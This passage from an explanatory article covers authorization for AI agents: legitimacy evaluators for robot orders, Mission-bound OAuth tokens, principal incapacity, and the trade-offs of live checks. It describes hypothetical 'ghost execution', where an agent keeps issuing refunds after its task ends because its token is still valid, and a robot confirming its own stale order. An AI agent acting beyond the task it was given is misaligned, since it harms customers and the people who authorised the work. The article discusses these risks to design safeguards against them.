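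| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:28:45 | A warehouse feed has reported trolley 4 at bay 7, and the evaluator records the order as legitimate until 18:33:45 |
| 18:30:06 | The feed reports trolley 4 at bay 4 |
| 18:30:08 | The evaluator denies the order and suspends its legitimacy |

The evaluator's report lists the signature as valid, the action as within scope and the decision as "denied". An auditor can therefore tell an outdated order from a forged one. APS, an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, similarly reports whether a record is intact separately from whether it is true.

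McPhillips wants the decision to depend on four inputs alone:

decision = f(recorded state, evidence, policy, time)

Two evaluators with the same inputs should then reach the same decision, and an auditor can repeat it later. But if the feed reports the wrong bay, every evaluator will make the same mistake.

The robot may notice that the trolley is missing, but McPhillips says it should not make the final decision about whether its order still holds. A robot with a faulty camera could mistake trolley 9 for trolley 4 and confirm its own order. Other sources should supply evidence, the evaluator should suspend the old order, and the robot should wait for a new authorization. If the original envelope names bay 7, the robot will also need a new key for bay 4, because the legitimacy check can't change what a key is for.

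Ghosh applies the same principle to messages. PCM never treats a claim as proven if it rests only on the agent's own report, and in the tests it left all 72 such claims unproven.

McPhillips recommends this separation but doesn't require it, and each deployment decides which sources count as independent. Two feeds with different signing keys aren't independent if both read the same faulty sensor. A verifier can also skip the legitimacy check. Software that performs only AgentEnvelope's nine offline checks would still accept the order for bay 7.

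Even after a careful check, someone could move the trolley between the evaluator's decision and the robot's arrival. Bucci and Lu consider such a race unavoidable when someone withdraws authority just as an agent uses it. They want rules that settle in advance whether an action already under way may finish.

### When the task is over

An order can also lose its purpose while the facts about it remain true. The trolley might still be at bay 7 after the customer has cancelled the delivery it was meant for. By 2 p.m., an agent might have finished refunding everyone affected by a late delivery, but still have a token that lasts until midnight. If it goes on to refund other orders within the same limits, the payment service will accept each request. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". Renewing a token doesn't prevent it, because a renewal at 3 a.m. doesn't establish that anyone still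 wants the task requested at 9 a.m. the day before.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July, proposes a record of the whole task, called a Mission. A person approves the Mission, which ties together all the tokens the agent obtains for that task. According to *Mission-Bound OAuth*, a series of articles on the proposal, the authorization server keeps the record and uses it to control token issuance, delegation and the end of the task.

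If the manager closed the Mission at 2 p.m., the server could refuse to issue more tokens for it. But a token the agent already had would keep working until midnight unless the payment service also checked that the Mission was still open.

Someone or something still has to close the Mission. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* warns against relying on the software that keeps an agent running to close it, because an agent's session can survive a restart even though nobody wants the task any more. A server could close the late-delivery Mission automatically after the last affected customer gets a refund, but the end of a Mission to "keep customers happy" would be harder to define.

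The server's role makes the proposal closer to issued than to derived authority, and the last article in the series questions whether OAuth is the right place for Missions. Dick Hardt's AAuth protocol has a similar record of the task, but Bucci and colleagues note that it doesn't currently support narrowing authority at each handover.

Bucci and colleagues also ask what should happen when the person behind a task can no longer direct it. They distinguish five conditions: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. Suppose the shop's owner has a stroke while an agent is paying her suppliers. If she were impaired, the agent could continue with payments she had approved for that situation, but it would not treat her new instructions as authoritative. If she became unresponsive, authority would pass to someone she had named in advance.

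This would prevent an agent from following its last valid grant indefinitely, but somebody has to determine the owner's condition. Bucci and colleagues suggest using signs such as how often she responds and whether her behaviour has changed, but they leave open who should have the authority to decide. A system that used these signs would have to monitor her, and it might mistake a holiday for an illness.

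### The cost of checking again

A robot that has to consult an evaluator before every order again depends on a server, a dependence that derivation was meant to avoid. Bucci and Lu would have systems refuse any action they can't verify, even during a network failure, so the robot would stop whenever it couldn't reach the evaluator. Bucci and colleagues allow exceptions, such as emergency access, if designers justify them beforehand.

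McPhillips summarizes his position as "Offline authority, hosted accountability" and insists that checking a signature must never require a hosted service. But a robot that needs a current legitimacy decision still needs a source for that decision.

One answer is to run the evaluator in the same building as the trolley, the sensors and the robot, so that the check could continue while the internet connection is down. Fenoglio and Treleaven divide the work similarly. When a clinic asks to train a model on a hospital's data, the hospital first checks the clinic's token and proof of possession against stored keys, then consults its own records on matters such as patient consent. A local check works when the organization that performs the action also has the relevant facts, but it doesn't help a payment service that needs to know whether the shop has closed a complaint.

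The robot could instead carry the evaluator's last decision and rely on it until it expires. In McPhillips's example, however, the trolley moves 81 seconds after the decision is made, and the decision stays valid for another 3 minutes and 39 seconds after the move. A robot that was offline during that time would go to the wrong bay.

A supporter of derivation can also accept the need for a server but give it less power. If the robot requires both a valid signature and the evaluator's approval, a compromised evaluator can block good orders and approve outdated ones. But unlike a compromised authorization server that issues tokens, it can't create an order the customer never signed.

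Whether the live check is worthwhile depends on how often the facts change and how often the evaluator is unreachable. McPhillips's draft contains sample records but no measurements of either. If trolleys move at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that one has moved since a report *t* hours ago is

1 − e^(−λt)

If a trolley moves once an hour on average, a five-minute-old report of its position has an 8% chance of being out of date, compared with about 0.1% for a five-second-old one. If the evaluator were unreachable 1% of the time, the warehouse would have to choose between delaying one order in a hundred and sending the robot to the wrong bay on up to eight in a hundred. It might still prefer the wasted trips if they did little harm, but probably not if the robot had been ordered to open a chemical store.

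Facts about the root usually change much more slowly. If Alice's right to approve refunds changes once every three years on average, a day-old list of approvers has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong about her. A payment service could therefore download that list every night and check live only whether the complaint is still open.
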